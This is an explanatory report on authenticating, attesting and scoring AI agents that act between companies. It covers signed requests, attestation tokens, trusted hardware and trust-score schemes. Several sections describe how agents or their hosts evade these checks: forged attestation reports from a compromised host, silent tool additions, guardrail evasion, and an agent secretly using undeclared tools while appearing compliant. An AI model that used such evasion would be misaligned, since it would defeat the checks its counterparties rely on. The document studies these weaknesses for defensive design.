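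At the November meeting, Jonathan Hoyland warned that anyone can publish someone else's public key at their own address. A fraudster might copy Northfield's key and try to pass off Northfield's well-behaved traffic as their own. The September draft makes this hard by requiring every signature to cover the location of the keys, which for Northfield's agent is northfield.example. Meunier and Major also recommend that the directory server sign the directory with the private key for each public key listed, which shows that the publisher hasn't just copied the public keys.

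### Weaknesses the authors accept

Northfield's agent could have signed only the host name and the location of its keys, with an expiry 24 hours ahead, the longest period the draft recommends. Anyone who got hold of the three headers could then attach them to other requests to manufacturer.example until the signature expired, for any page and with any content. Encryption hides the headers from an eavesdropper on the network, but a copy might turn up in a server log or at a proxy.

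Meunier and Major know this and still let agents sign the minimum, which fits their aim of keeping the protocol simple for both sides. Stricter rules also have drawbacks. A signature over the full address fails if a proxy reorders the query at the end of the address. One-time numbers would let a site catch repeats, but all of the site's servers would have to share a record of the numbers they had seen and update it in a single step, so the draft leaves that choice to each site. Signing each request separately also adds data, but Meunier and Major don't accept that as a reason to reuse a signature. Rijo reports that Cloudflare advises letting signatures expire after about a minute, because it doesn't check one-time numbers for ordinary Web Bot Auth traffic.

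The content of a request is also unprotected by default. To protect it, an agent has to add a hash of the content in a header called Content-Digest and sign that header. Meunier and Major don't require this because most automated traffic only reads pages and has no content to protect, and agents that do send content would have to hold all of it in memory to compute the hash before sending. Omitting the hash is reasonable when an agent reads the parts page, but not when it sends the supplier's bank details. Without the hash, somebody at a proxy could replace the account number and the signature would still be valid. A site can refuse a request that lacks a signed hash and ask the agent for a new signature that covers one.

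The protocol has no way to revoke a key. If a thief steals Northfield's private key, Northfield can remove the public key from its directory, but it can't use the protocol to warn sites that have stored a copy. Each site will go on accepting the key until its copy expires, which takes a day in the draft's sample directory. Meunier and Major describe short signature lifetimes as the only faster remedy, but these help only against copied signatures, since a thief with the private key can sign new requests with new times. A site also has to keep its stored keys when a directory is unreachable, because otherwise a brief outage at Northfield would cut off its agent at every site.

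Finally, an operator can abandon an address with a bad reputation and set up another. Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this, because the protocol "targets honest clients that want to be recognised across requests". Anyone who attaches trust scores to addresses will have to deal with this separately.

These compromises seem sensible for reading public web pages. A copied signature might let someone read the parts page in Northfield's name, which would do little harm. The minimum is too weak for orders and payments, so a company that accepts signed requests for either should require short lifetimes, one-time numbers and a signed hash of the content.

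### The Signature Agent Card

A signature gives the manufacturer a name but no description to go with it. Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026), in *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, propose a small public file in which an operator describes its agent. Northfield's card might contain these fields:

| Field | Northfield's entry | Use to the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| `client_name` | Northfield Parts Finder | A readable name for the logs |
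| `contacts` | An email address | Someone to write to when the agent misbehaves |
| `jwks_uri` | The address of the key directory | Finding the keys |
| `trigger` | `fetcher` | A user started the request (`crawler` would mean the agent scans sites by itself) |
| `targeted-content` | Bearing specifications | What the agent is looking for |
| `rate-expectation` | Average 1 request per second, at most 10 | A sign of trouble if the agent sends 500 |
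| `rfc9309-compliance` | `Allow`, `Disallow` | Which rules in robots.txt, a site's instructions to automated visitors, the agent follows |

Nearly all the fields are optional. The format extends a file that OAuth software uses to describe applications, so an operator with one of those files already has a valid card. The agent can put the card's address in its `Signature-Agent` header, and the site can use the card to find the keys.

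A site can also find cards through a registry, which in this proposal is a list of addresses that anyone can publish. A trade association could keep a list of bearing makers' agents, for example, and the manufacturer could trust the association's judgment. Guerreiro and colleagues describe how a registry can notify its users when it adds or removes an agent, which would be faster than waiting for them to download the list again.

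Operators write their own cards, so they can make false claims. Guerreiro and colleagues warn that malicious actors may list properties that belong to someone else, and they tell sites to reject cards with invalid signatures. But a valid signature wouldn't make the contents true. Northfield could describe its agent as looking for bearing specifications and use it to copy the whole site. The card is most useful for claims a site can check against the agent's behavior, such as its request rate.

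The proposal was also unfinished in June. It had no agreed format for request rates, and its privacy section contained only some advice on access logs and a "TODO". The September protocol draft cites version 03 of the card, which was still under its authors' names rather than the working group's.

### Which agents sign, and who checks

Cloudflare began accepting signatures as proof of identity in July 2025, and the following month it added a category for agents that act for individual users. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* sets out the conditions for this category. End users must direct the agent, the platform it runs on must sign its requests, and the agent must comply with Cloudflare's policy.

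OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its outbound requests, according to Rijo. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service companies use to run agents, signs the traffic from its browsers. Google signs only some of the requests from its Google-Agent, calls the system experimental, and advises sites to keep checking network addresses by default, with signatures as a supplement. Vercel, Shopify and Stytch also support the protocol.

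Meta seems to be the latest company to start signing its agents' requests. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Jérôme Segura of DataDome, a bot-detection company, has seen signatures since about October 12 on some requests from Muse, Meta's personal agent, and from a Meta program that indexes web pages. Muse browses and shops for people from cloud servers, and it had not identified itself before. Meta hadn't announced the change, and its public documentation at the end of October still described only a check of network addresses. DataDome now checks the signatures for its customers, but Segura found relatively few signed requests and wrote that DataDome still needs other ways to recognize Meta's agents.

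Several of the largest operators sign at least some of their requests, but Google's and Meta's coverage is partial, and no figure exists for the share of all agent traffic that is signed. A site that relied on signatures alone would fail to recognize many legitimate agents.

A signature identifies the owner of the key, who may not be the company using the agent. Amazon's service signs with its own key, though it plans to offer keys for individual customers. Browserbase, which rents out browsers to agents, announced that it would also sign for its customers. If Northfield rents a browser from a platform that uses one key for everybody, the manufacturer will learn only the platform's name, and a fraudster who rents from the same platform will look identical. Meunier and Major recommend a separate key pair for each automated client and advise against sharing a key between unrelated agents.

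Browserbase also promised to "assert the good intentions" of its customers' agents in a cryptographically secure way, but a Web Bot Auth signature can't prove intentions. Browserbase could screen its customers and refuse to sign for bad ones, but the manufacturer would then be relying on that screening and not on the cryptography.

Two signatures on one request would solve part of this problem. Northfield's agent could sign first, and the rented browser could add a signature that covers the agent's, so the manufacturer would see both names. Meunier and Major caution that the signatures show only that the browser passed on a request carrying the agent's signature. They don't show that Northfield authorized the browser to act on its behalf, because the protocol doesn't yet cover delegation.

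The person behind the agent is even harder to identify. When thousands of people use the same assistant, a site that blocks the assistant's address because of one abusive user also blocks everyone else. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes agents as intermediaries that hide users from the sites they visit. According to Rijo's *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026), Cloudflare's remedy is a Hashed User ID, a scrambled identifier that lets a site act against one account without affecting the others. Such an identifier would need careful limits to protect users' privacy. A new coalition, whose members nobody has named, is taking the wider problem of agent identity to the IETF.

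### Signing purchases

Online shops have more at stake than the owner of a parts page. Suppose the manufacturer also sells spare parts to the public, and a customer's agent tries to buy a $40 seal. Visa's *From bot to buyer* notes that purchases by agents often trigger older fraud systems, so the shop may reject a real customer's order. If it relaxes the fraud checks, it may accept an order from a thief using stolen card numbers.

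In October 2025, Visa launched its Trusted Agent Protocol, developed with Cloudflare, to help shops recognize approved agents (Visa, 2025). An approved agent signs its requests and can tell the shop whether it is looking up product details or making a purchase, and whether the customer has an account or has dealt with the shop before. It can also send payment data. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* describes separate signatures for recognizing the customer and making the payment.

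The cryptography is the same as in Web Bot Auth, but the rules are stricter. *Securing agentic commerce*, by Lohe and Allen, describes how Cloudflare checks these requests for shops. According to VentureBeat, shops or their providers validate the signatures against Visa's registry of approved agents.

| | Web Bot Auth | Trusted Agent Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the keys | The operator's own web address | A directory that Visa runs |
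| Who can take part | Anyone with a web address | Agents that Visa has approved |
| One-time number | Optional | Required |
| Stated purpose | Optional | Browsing or paying |
| Information about the customer | Outside the protocol | Whether the shop already knows the customer |

When the agent tries to buy the seal, Cloudflare confirms that the signature headers are present, finds the key in Visa's directory and checks the times. It then checks that nobody has recently used the one-time number and that the tag marks the request as a payment. Finally, it rebuilds the signed text and tests the signature. A thief who copied the request couldn't buy a second seal with it, because Cloudflare would recognize the number.

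Visa also reviews the operators in its directory and can remove them, which Web Bot Auth does not provide for. The shop no longer has to judge an unfamiliar web address by itself, but it depends on Visa's approval process, and the operator has to apply to Visa before its agent can take part. Mastercard runs a similar scheme, Agent Pay, with its own directory, so an operator may have to register more than once. American Express also plans to use Web Bot Auth, according to a Cloudflare press release (2025).

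The specifications aren't yet fully consistent. Lohe and Allen write that a browsing agent should use the tag `agent-browser-auth` and a paying agent `agent-payer-auth`, but their sample request uses the ordinary `web-bot-auth` tag. It also lacks the `Signature-Agent` header that the September draft requires, and its signature is valid for an hour. The sample is older than the draft, and a developer who copied it today would produce requests that don't conform to the draft. Some newer tools handle both protocols. For example, the mppx toolkit from MPP signs an agent's first request and every paid retry with a new timestamp and one-time number.

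Agents have begun making real purchases. Rijo mentions a first card payment by an agent in the Netherlands, made through Mastercard's scheme, and Visa reports that its methods for identifying agents and authenticating cardholders now work in live environments in Europe. Neither gives the number of purchases. In an announcement with Visa, the network company Akamai said it combines signatures with data on each agent's behavior and network connection, so that a shop can spot an approved agent that starts acting strangely.

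## The case for attesting what an agent runs

Suppose the bearing supplier's agent has signed every request to the manufacturer's ordering system for six months without trouble. In that time, the supplier's staff may have moved it to a cheaper model, rewritten its instructions and connected it to a tool that edits payment records. Its signatures would still be valid because the key is the same.

This matters less with ordinary software, such as a payroll program, because the code largely determines what it does and companies usually test a new version before installing it. An agent's behavior also depends on its model, tools and system prompt (its standing instructions), and an employee may be able to change the prompt by editing a text file. Supporters of attestation therefore want the manufacturer to check what the agent is running as well as who runs it.

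In *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, Zhou (2026) describes "silent capability escalation," in which, for example, a company certifies an agent to write and test code, and the agent later adds a web browser from a plugin marketplace while its credentials remain valid. An attacker could also replace a tool with a malicious one that has the same name and version number. A hash of the agent's program may not reveal either change, because the program can stay the same while the tools it calls change. Zhou proposes putting a hash of the complete tool list in the agent's certificate, covering each tool's name, version, code and permissions. A system receiving the agent's requests would refuse access as soon as the current hash differed from the certified one.

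A swapped model can be even harder to notice from outside. In tests for *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) secretly replaced an agent's model with an older one. The older model did the job, so its answers did not reveal the swap.

### Attester, verifier and relying party

Inside one company, SPIRE can already check a program's hash before issuing a certificate. Between companies, the evidence has to cross a network, and engineers call this remote attestation. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) is the IETF's general model of it and defines three roles. The attester, here the supplier's server, produces evidence about itself. The verifier compares the evidence with approved values, called reference values, and issues a signed result. The relying party, here the ordering system, uses the result to decide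 what to allow.

One company can take more than one role, so the manufacturer could run its own verifier instead of paying an outside firm. Evidence can reach the verifier in two ways. In the "background-check" model, the agent sends its evidence to the ordering system, which forwards it to the verifier and waits for the result. In the "passport" model, the agent sends its evidence to the verifier first, then shows the signed result to any company that asks. The passport model would suit a supplier with hundreds of customers, but all of them would need to understand the same kind of result. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) lists two IETF drafts on attestation results that were still in progress in May.

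Birkholz and colleagues also separate the part of a machine that takes measurements from the part it measures. Without this separation, a tampered program could report the hash of the approved version. Computers often separate the two by using layers, each of which measures the next before it starts. Read-only code measures the program that starts the operating system, that program measures the operating system, and the operating system can measure the agent. Nothing measures the read-only code, so the verifier has to trust someone's assurance about it, usually the hardware manufacturer's.

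### One exchange, step by step

The Entity Attestation Token (EAT), published as RFC 9711 in 2025, is a standard format for evidence and results. It is a signed list of claims, such as the name and version of a piece of software or a measurement of it. Nguyen and Husain list standard claims for AI models and tools as future work, but EAT lets companies add their own.

If the supplier's agent wants to move a delivery date, the exchange might go like this:

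1. The ordering system sends the agent a nonce, a random one-time value.
2. A measuring program on the supplier's server records which model the agent uses and computes hashes of its tool list and system prompt.
3. The measuring program puts these values and the nonce in a token and signs it with an attestation key.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, and then compares the model and the two hashes with the reference values.
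5. The ordering system accepts or refuses the request.

The token's contents might look like this, before signing (the last three names are invented, and the dots replace most of each hash):

```
{
  "eat_nonce": "q7Xw2LmZ9pRt4KcV",
  "iat": 1796115600,
  "model": "example-model-4.1",
  "tools_sha256": "5b1e07d4...",
  "prompt_sha256": "c90a6f21..."
}
```

The decision in the last step can be to grant limited permission. Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, in *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*, give the example of allowing a payment only up to a limit. The manufacturer could let an agent with an unfamiliar prompt look up delivery dates but not change them.

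The nonce prevents replays. A signed timestamp (the `iat` claim) can do much the same without the extra message, but only if the verifier trusts the clock that produced it. Even a fresh report describes a single moment, and Birkholz and colleagues point out that the machine's state could change immediately afterward.

A fraudster could run the same model, tools and prompt as the supplier's agent and pass the comparison, so the ordering system also has to authenticate the agent to check whose it is. According to Lundblade and colleagues, authentication keys belong to a user or a service, while attestation keys belong to particular devices and come from the manufacturer.

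### How ATI works

In November 2026, Nguyen and Husain of California State Polytechnic University, Pomona, published ATI, which combines identity and attestation for agents that belong to different organizations. In October, they had looked at the public code of several open-source tools, including Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit. Any that check an agent's model or tools do so only within the organization that runs the agent, whereas ATI sends the evidence to the organization that receives the request.

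Each organization runs its own certificate authority, called an AgentCA. The manufacturer and the supplier exchange their AgentCAs' public keys and need no shared authority above them. Each AgentCA can vouch only for its own organization's agents, so an attacker who took over the supplier's AgentCA could vouch for fake supplier agents but not fake manufacturer agents.

An agent generates a key pair, and its identifier is the SHA-256 hash of the public key. Nobody can pick another agent's identifier, because finding a second key with the same hash isn't feasible. The drawback is that replacing the key changes the identifier, whereas in Web Bot Auth an operator can replace keys and keep its name. ATI doesn't cover key replacement.

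The AgentCA then issues the agent an identity token in one of the WIMSE formats. The token can record the approved model, the approved tool list and a hash of the approved system prompt. If it does, the agent must send a freshly signed report of its current setup with every request. A proxy in front of the manufacturer's agent checks the request's signature, the token's issuer and expiry date, and whether the manufacturer has revoked the sender. It also compares the report with the record in the token. If any check fails, the proxy blocks the request.

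Suppose an employee at the supplier adds "always ask for the earliest delivery date" to the prompt without telling anyone. The prompt's hash changes, the next report no longer matches the token, and the proxy refuses the request. The agent can't deal with the manufacturer again until the employee restores the old prompt or the supplier's AgentCA approves the new one.

The approved values come from the supplier, however, so a match shows only that the agent runs what the supplier approved, not that the approval was sensible. A dishonest supplier could approve a dishonest prompt. Even so, the supplier has to sign for each change, which could help the manufacturer in a later dispute over an order.

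### The released package and the simulation

Nguyen and Husain released ATI as an open-source package containing a Python library, a command-line tool and the checking proxy. They ran their experiments on a separate simulation, which differs from the package in ways that matter for attestation.

| | Released package | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | A proxy in front of each organization's agents | Eight simulated organizations in one process |
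| Agent whose setup it checks | The one sending the request | The one about to answer it |
| Evidence | A signed report | A direct comparison, with no signature |
| Frequency | Every request, if the token has a record | Once, when a request first enters the federation |

The main experimental result comes from the simulation, where all the checks together raised the share of attacks stopped from 43% to 84%. Nobody has yet published a test of the signed reports that would pass between a supplier and a manufacturer.

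The simulated checks were also simpler than those a real system would need. The simulation checked only one tool, a web search, by its module and function names. A poisoned version that kept both names would presumably have passed. Nguyen and Husain write that a signature would have added nothing, because no separate, untrusted party produced the measurements. That is true of a simulation in one process, but between two companies, a separate, untrusted party does produce them.

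### When the host lies

An ATI report comes from the host, the machine that runs the calling agent. Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that ATI can detect unauthorized changes on a trustworthy host but not false reports from a compromised one.

An attacker who controls the supplier's server could give the agent a new prompt with instructions to redirect payments, and keep a copy of the old prompt on disk. The measuring program, which the attacker also controls, would hash the old prompt and sign the report with the real key. The report would pass every check at the manufacturer. The supplier could also do this itself.

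ATI can still catch many ordinary failures, such as an employee's unapproved edit or a plugin that updates itself. It can also catch an attacker who can change the prompt file but not the measuring program. It provides little protection against deliberate deception by an operator, which the manufacturer has the most reason to worry about with companies it barely knows.

The token format doesn't solve this problem. Lundblade and colleagues note that some attesters keep their keys in highly tamper-resistant hardware, while others may "rely solely on simple software defenses." The manufacturer therefore needs to find out what protects the attestation key before relying on a token.

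### What protected hardware adds

The usual remedy is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a computer that isolates a program from everything else on the machine. Otsuka and colleagues explain that a TEE protects the program from the operating system and even the hardware's owner, and keeps the program's data encrypted in memory. Intel, AMD and Arm sell the technology. When a program starts in a TEE, the platform computes a hash of it. The platform can later sign a report containing that hash, using a key that the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to access. The verifier checks the signature against a certificate from the chip manufacturer or the cloud company.

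If the supplier's measuring program ran in a TEE, an administrator at the supplier couldn't alter it without changing its hash. ATI doesn't include this, though Nguyen and Husain suggest it as an improvement.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system with a related purpose. It is meant to let developers prove that an agent's replies passed through a guardrail, a filter that blocks unsafe or false output, without revealing the agent itself. The open-source guardrail sits in a small wrapper program that controls all of the agent's inputs and outputs. Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a kind of TEE, hashed the wrapper as it started, and the developer then loaded the private agent into it. For each reply, the enclave signed a report containing the wrapper's hash and a hash of the question and answer. A user could compute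 the expected wrapper hash from the public code and compare it with the one in the report.

The team tested the system by changing a line of the guardrail, a byte of the report or the text of the reply, and the checks caught every change. Running in the enclave made the guardrail and the agent's replies 25% to 38% slower. Producing a report took about 98 milliseconds and checking one took about 5. Because the enclave has to hold a whole operating system in memory, it needed a machine that cost $0.192 an hour, compared with about a cent for one that could run the agent without an enclave. A supplier with one ordering agent could tolerate the extra cost, but it would add up for a company with thousands.

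Jin and colleagues warn developers against advertising this attestation as proof of safety. The content filter they used missed almost half of the unsafe messages in their test data. The hardware also doesn't measure the private agent, so a malicious developer could tune it to evade the guardrail, or have it run commands inside the enclave if the wrapper allows that. Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers load only prompts, not code, at this stage.

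The model itself is harder to attest because many agents send their queries to one that runs on another company's servers. *VET Your Agent* (2025) considers TEEs well suited to agents that run an open model locally. Attesting a hosted model would require the model company to change its serving systems, which the paper considers infeasible for most large services. The agent that Jin and colleagues tested used GPT-5.1 as a hosted model. Their wrapper's public code shows which service it contacts, and the wrapper can check that it has reached the real one, but the user still has to trust that service to run the model it advertises.

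The time attestation takes may also limit how often an agent can do it. In *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)*, Sharma (2026) estimates that a full hardware attestation takes 200 milliseconds or more and proposes doing one per period, such as every 60 seconds for healthcare. The design also ties each permission to the measured program, so other software on the same machine can't use a stolen copy of the permission. Sharma hasn't tested the design on production hardware.

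### Published attacks on protected hardware

Researchers have repeatedly broken these protections. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) placed a device between a server's processor and its memory and used it to extract an Intel attestation key. They could then sign false reports for any software. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation for graphics chips while running programs with no protection. The equipment, mostly secondhand, cost less than $1,000.

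Two other attacks need only software. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* describes how a team at ETH Zurich exploited the way AMD server processors set up their memory at startup. The attack worked every time, and it lets whoever controls the host machine read protected memory and forge attestation reports. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the secret at the root of attestation from the first generation of AMD processors with SEV-SNP, the company's current protection. With that secret, an attacker can make an outdated, vulnerable machine look fully updated. AMD replied that it didn't need to act because the attack depends on a flaw it had already disclosed. A cautious verifier could reject reports from that generation of chips.

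Intel and AMD consider attacks that require physical access out of scope. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against." The risk to the manufacturer depends on where the supplier's agent runs. If the server is in the supplier's own building, a dishonest supplier could open it and attempt the $1,000 attack. If the supplier rents space from a large cloud company, it can't touch the hardware or control the host, and the manufacturer has to trust the cloud company instead.

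Chuang and colleagues report that some users of TEEs have started checking where a machine is, or accepting only particular processors in buildings they consider secure. These precautions seem right for payments and other high-value requests. For a lower-stakes request such as a change of delivery date, even imperfect hardware helps, because a dishonest supplier would have to break into a processor instead of editing one line of a report.

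### Frequent changes to prompts and tools

Companies may adjust an agent's prompt every week and add tools whenever they find useful ones. If each change invalidates the agent's credentials, its operator may decide that attestation is more trouble than it's worth.

Zhou replies that an agent's capabilities and its working context change at different rates. The model, the tools and their permissions determine what the agent can do. Zhou expects these to change rarely and thinks a person or organization should approve each change. Conversations, memories and users' instructions change all the time, so the hash leaves them out. The supplier's agent could handle a thousand delivery dates without a new certificate.

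The line is less clear for system prompts, which ATI hashes. Some operators insert the date or the customer's name into the prompt, so a hash of the finished text would change every day or with every customer. These operators would need to hash the fixed part separately. Agents that look for new tools as they work are a harder case, because Zhou wants to prevent agents from adding tools without asking, and these agents are useful because they can.

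Birkholz and colleagues allow a verifier to accept a set or range of reference values, so for a planned change the manufacturer could accept both the old and the new prompt during the week the supplier updates its servers. In ATI, the supplier's own AgentCA approves changes, so the supplier can issue a new token without asking the manufacturer.

Another approach is to attest an agent's actions. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes a system for high-performance computing that checks an agent's observed actions against limits derived from its authorized job. Rewording the prompt wouldn't matter as long as the agent stayed within those limits.

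### Confidential prompts and tools

The supplier may also consider its prompt a trade secret. ATI's token contains only a hash of the prompt, so the manufacturer can check for a match without reading the text. The hash gives little protection to a short or predictable prompt, because someone could hash guesses at the wording until one matches.

The token also includes the approved model and the list of tools, and Zhou acknowledges that these details can reveal valuable information to competitors. Zhou suggests BBS+ signatures, which let an agent prove selected facts about its certificate and hide the rest. For example, an agent could prove that its certificate is valid and that its request rate is below some limit without naming its tools. Checking a certificate took 13.8 milliseconds with this and another privacy feature, compared with about 0.1 milliseconds in the basic version. Both times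 are short compared with a call to a model, which usually takes seconds.

The passport model is a simpler solution. The supplier shows its full evidence to one verifier that both companies trust, and the manufacturer receives only the result. Birkholz and colleagues recommend choosing carefully who receives the evidence, because an attacker who learns that a machine runs weak software can target it more precisely. Before sharing evidence, a wary supplier can ask the verifier to attest its own software.

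These methods hide an agent's configuration, but Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that ATI's certificates and logs can still reveal which organizations work together and how they communicate. They also acknowledge that ATI doesn't yet have full privacy controls for those records.

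## The case for trust scores

Even if the bearing supplier's agent passes every check described so far, the manufacturer doesn't know whether it does its job well. The agent might ask for impossible delivery dates or change orders that nobody wanted changed.

Supporters of trust scores want the manufacturer to assess an agent by its past behavior, which proof of identity doesn't show. The manufacturer can record that behavior in its own logs without access to the supplier's servers, so scoring works even for agents that use a hosted model and are hard to attest.

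A score also gives the manufacturer options between refusing a new agent and trusting it fully. Northfield's agent could at first only read the parts page, then bid on small orders after a month without trouble and on larger ones after a year. Companies already treat new employees and new customers this way. Scoring requires a name that stays the same between visits, which signed requests can provide.

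### Turning a record into a number

A common way to compute a score is the beta reputation rule:

`score = (good outcomes + 1) / (good outcomes + bad outcomes + 2)`

The rule treats the agent's chance of behaving well as an unknown number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely at first. Each outcome makes some values more likely and others less, and the formula gives the average of all the values, weighted by how likely each one is. In effect, every agent starts with one imaginary good outcome and one imaginary bad one.

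| Good | Bad | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 2/3 | 0.67 |
| 98 | 2 | 99/102 | 0.97 |
| 50 | 50 | 51/102 | 0.50 |

The imaginary outcomes keep short records from looking too good. With a simple percentage, an agent with one success would get 100% and rank above the agent with 98 successes out of 100. But the first and last rows have the same score, even though the manufacturer knows nothing about the first agent and knows that the last one fails half the time. It therefore needs to see the number of outcomes next to the score.

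It can improve the rule by giving outcomes different weights.

To account for age, the manufacturer might halve an outcome's weight every three months. If the 98 good outcomes are a year old and the two bad ones are from this week, the good ones count as about six, and the score falls from 0.97 to 0.70.

**Task.** The manufacturer can keep separate counts for each job. An agent with 98 good changes of delivery date and no history with bank details would score 0.99 for the first job and 0.50 for the second.

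A trust score can weight orders by their value. Suppose 98 orders for $50 went well and two orders for $10,000 went badly. If each $1,000 counts as one outcome, and the calculation starts with one good and one bad imaginary outcome, the score is 0.22. With a smaller unit, the imaginary outcomes would have almost no effect on the score.

The required score also depends on how much money is at stake. If accepting a good request saves the manufacturer $50 of staff time and accepting a bad one costs $450, accepting saves money on average when the chance of a good outcome is above 450/500, or 0.90. The agent with 0.97 qualifies. If a fraudulent change of bank details would cost $200,000, the same calculation gives 0.99975. An agent would need about 4,000 successful changes in a row to score that high, which is more than any supplier will make, so the manufacturer should keep making the phone call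 for these changes.

### AGTP-TRUST and signed scores

A company's own logs don't cover an agent it has never dealt with, so some designs let companies use each other's evidence. *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026) proposes a standard format for trust scores that one organization issues and others read. AGTP is Hood's proposed protocol for agents. The specification, AGTP-TRUST, is an individual Internet-Draft, which means no IETF working group has adopted it.

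Hood uses a tier to describe an agent's verification and a separate trust score to describe its conduct. In Tier 1, the agent's registrar has checked proof of its identity, such as control of a web domain or an entry in a public log. In Tier 2, an organization has merely claimed the agent as its own, so the agent must carry a warning and can do little more than look things up unless it also has a certificate. Tier 3 is for experiments. The trust score ranges from 0 to 1 and changes with the agent's behavior, so a Tier 1 agent can have a lower score than a Tier 2 agent, such as 0.30 compared with 0.85.

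The draft names five possible inputs to the score and gives an example of each:

| Input | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `provenance` | How strong the evidence of the agent's identity is | 0.95 |
| `attestation` | Evidence about what the agent is running | 0.80 |
| `behavioral_history` | Breaches of permissions and budgets, rejected work, time in service | 0.70 |
| `peer_reputation` | Reports from other agents and authorities | None yet |
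| `compliance` | Recent cooperation with audits and other rules | 0.85 |

The overall score in this example is 0.78, although the four values average 0.825. Issuers can combine the inputs however they like, but Hood advises against a plain average because a high value for one input can offset a low value for another. New agents should get a score between 0.40 and 0.60.

The issuer signs the score together with the time it was computed, so nobody can alter it or put a new date on an old one. The system receiving the score should reject it if it is too old for the request. Hood suggests a maximum age of 24 hours for reading, five minutes for changing outside data and 30 seconds for purchases. The 30-second limit conflicts with another part of the draft, which lets issuers refresh the scores of purchasing agents every five minutes. At that rate, a score would be recent enough for a purchase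 only a tenth of the time.

Hood leaves the formula to the issuers and compares them to credit bureaus such as Experian, which compete on formulas they keep private. The draft also recommends that issuers publish their algorithm and weights, but it's hard to see why a company would do that if the formula is its main product. Without the formula, the manufacturer couldn't tell how much of a 0.78 score comes from good work and how much from paperwork.

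The manufacturer would also decide what happens when an agent scores low. Hood's examples are sending the request to a person, granting the agent fewer permissions and refusing to delegate work to it.

### ERC-8004 and public feedback

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed putting agents' records on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers copy so that no single company controls it. According to Singh (2026), people from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase wrote the proposal. The system, which has three registries, went live on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026.

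The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes the agent. The number comes with a digital token, and whoever owns the token owns the agent's entry and can transfer it.

The reputation registry stores feedback on agents. After an order, the manufacturer could post a value for the supplier's agent, with tags such as `successRate` showing what it measures. It could also link to a file with details of the task and proof of payment. The registry rejects feedback from the agent's owner and operators. A client can revoke its feedback, but the entry stays visible, and anyone can post a reply.

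The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work. A validator might redo the job with its own money at risk, or check a report from protected hardware. Ethereum's *ERC-8004* says security should be proportional to the value at risk, with examples from ordering pizza to medical diagnosis. Validation is the most secure option, but Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, found no working validation registry on the three blockchains they studied up to May 13.

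ERC-8004 has no standard formula for an overall score. Quicknode (2026), which runs a website for browsing the registries, explains that a client can post a quality rating, a response time or some other number. Averaging these would be meaningless, so the site uses only values that look like ratings from 0 to 100. It then uses a published formula to combine feedback, validation, reliability and resistance to fake reviewers into one score. Another site could calculate a different score from the same records.

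The registry can also summarize feedback, but the reader has to list the reviewers whose feedback should count, according to *erc8004 0.4.0*, a programming library's documentation on docs.rs. The manufacturer could list other bearing buyers it knows, which would protect it from strangers' fake reviews, but the registry would be of little use if none of those buyers had posted anything. By May 13, the three blockchains had more than 170,000 registered agents and 150,000 pieces of feedback, although Xiong and colleagues found widespread signs of manipulation.

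### AgentTrust and testing

A new agent has no record to score, but someone can test it before it does any real work. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) describes AgentTrust, an open-source program that checks whether an agent keeps to the abilities listed on its agent card. It reads the card and writes three kinds of test question. For an agent that looks up current weather, they might be:

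- a question within its declared abilities, such as the weather in Paris
- a request well outside them, such as scheduling a meeting
- a near miss, such as how much snow Boston got last winter

A separate AI model rates each reply from 0 to 1. If AgentTrust can also see the agent's internal log, it checks which tools the agent used and adjusts the rating:

| What the log shows | Effect |
|---|---|
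| The agent used a declared tool for a request it should have refused | Halves the score for that reply |
| It answered a weather question from memory, without looking anything up | Sets the score for that reply to zero |
| It used a tool that doesn't match any declared ability | Sets the agent's whole score to zero |

The log can show that an agent used an undeclared tool in the background before politely refusing a request. That agent would look perfect to someone who saw only the reply. Red Hat reports that most violations occurred on near misses.

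The manufacturer could run the full test on its own purchasing agent. Unless the supplier shared its logs, the manufacturer would have only the replies from the supplier's agent and would miss the polite refusal. Red Hat also acknowledges that the AI judge may have the same blind spots as the agent, that the tests cover only single exchanges, and that the method is harder to use on agents with dozens of tools. AgentTrust is an audit and doesn't yet block anything when a score is low.

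### Scoring products for companies

Inside one company, software can watch an agent continuously and update its trust score after every action. Microsoft (2026) released its Agent Governance Toolkit in April, and the documentation is detailed enough to work out how a score would change.

In Microsoft's *AgentMesh Identity and Trust* (2026), the toolkit's draft specification, scores run from 0 to 1,000 and new agents start at 500. The score has five inputs: policy compliance and security (25% each), output quality (20%), and efficiency and cooperation with other agents (15% each). Each input is a moving average in which the latest result counts for a tenth.

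According to Microsoft's tutorial *Advanced Trust & Behavior Monitoring*, a completed task counts as a perfect result for both compliance and output quality. If all five inputs start at the halfway point, the purchasing agent's first success adds about 22 points, and 21 successes in a row raise its score from 500 to just over 700. A failure then would lower the score by about 19 points.

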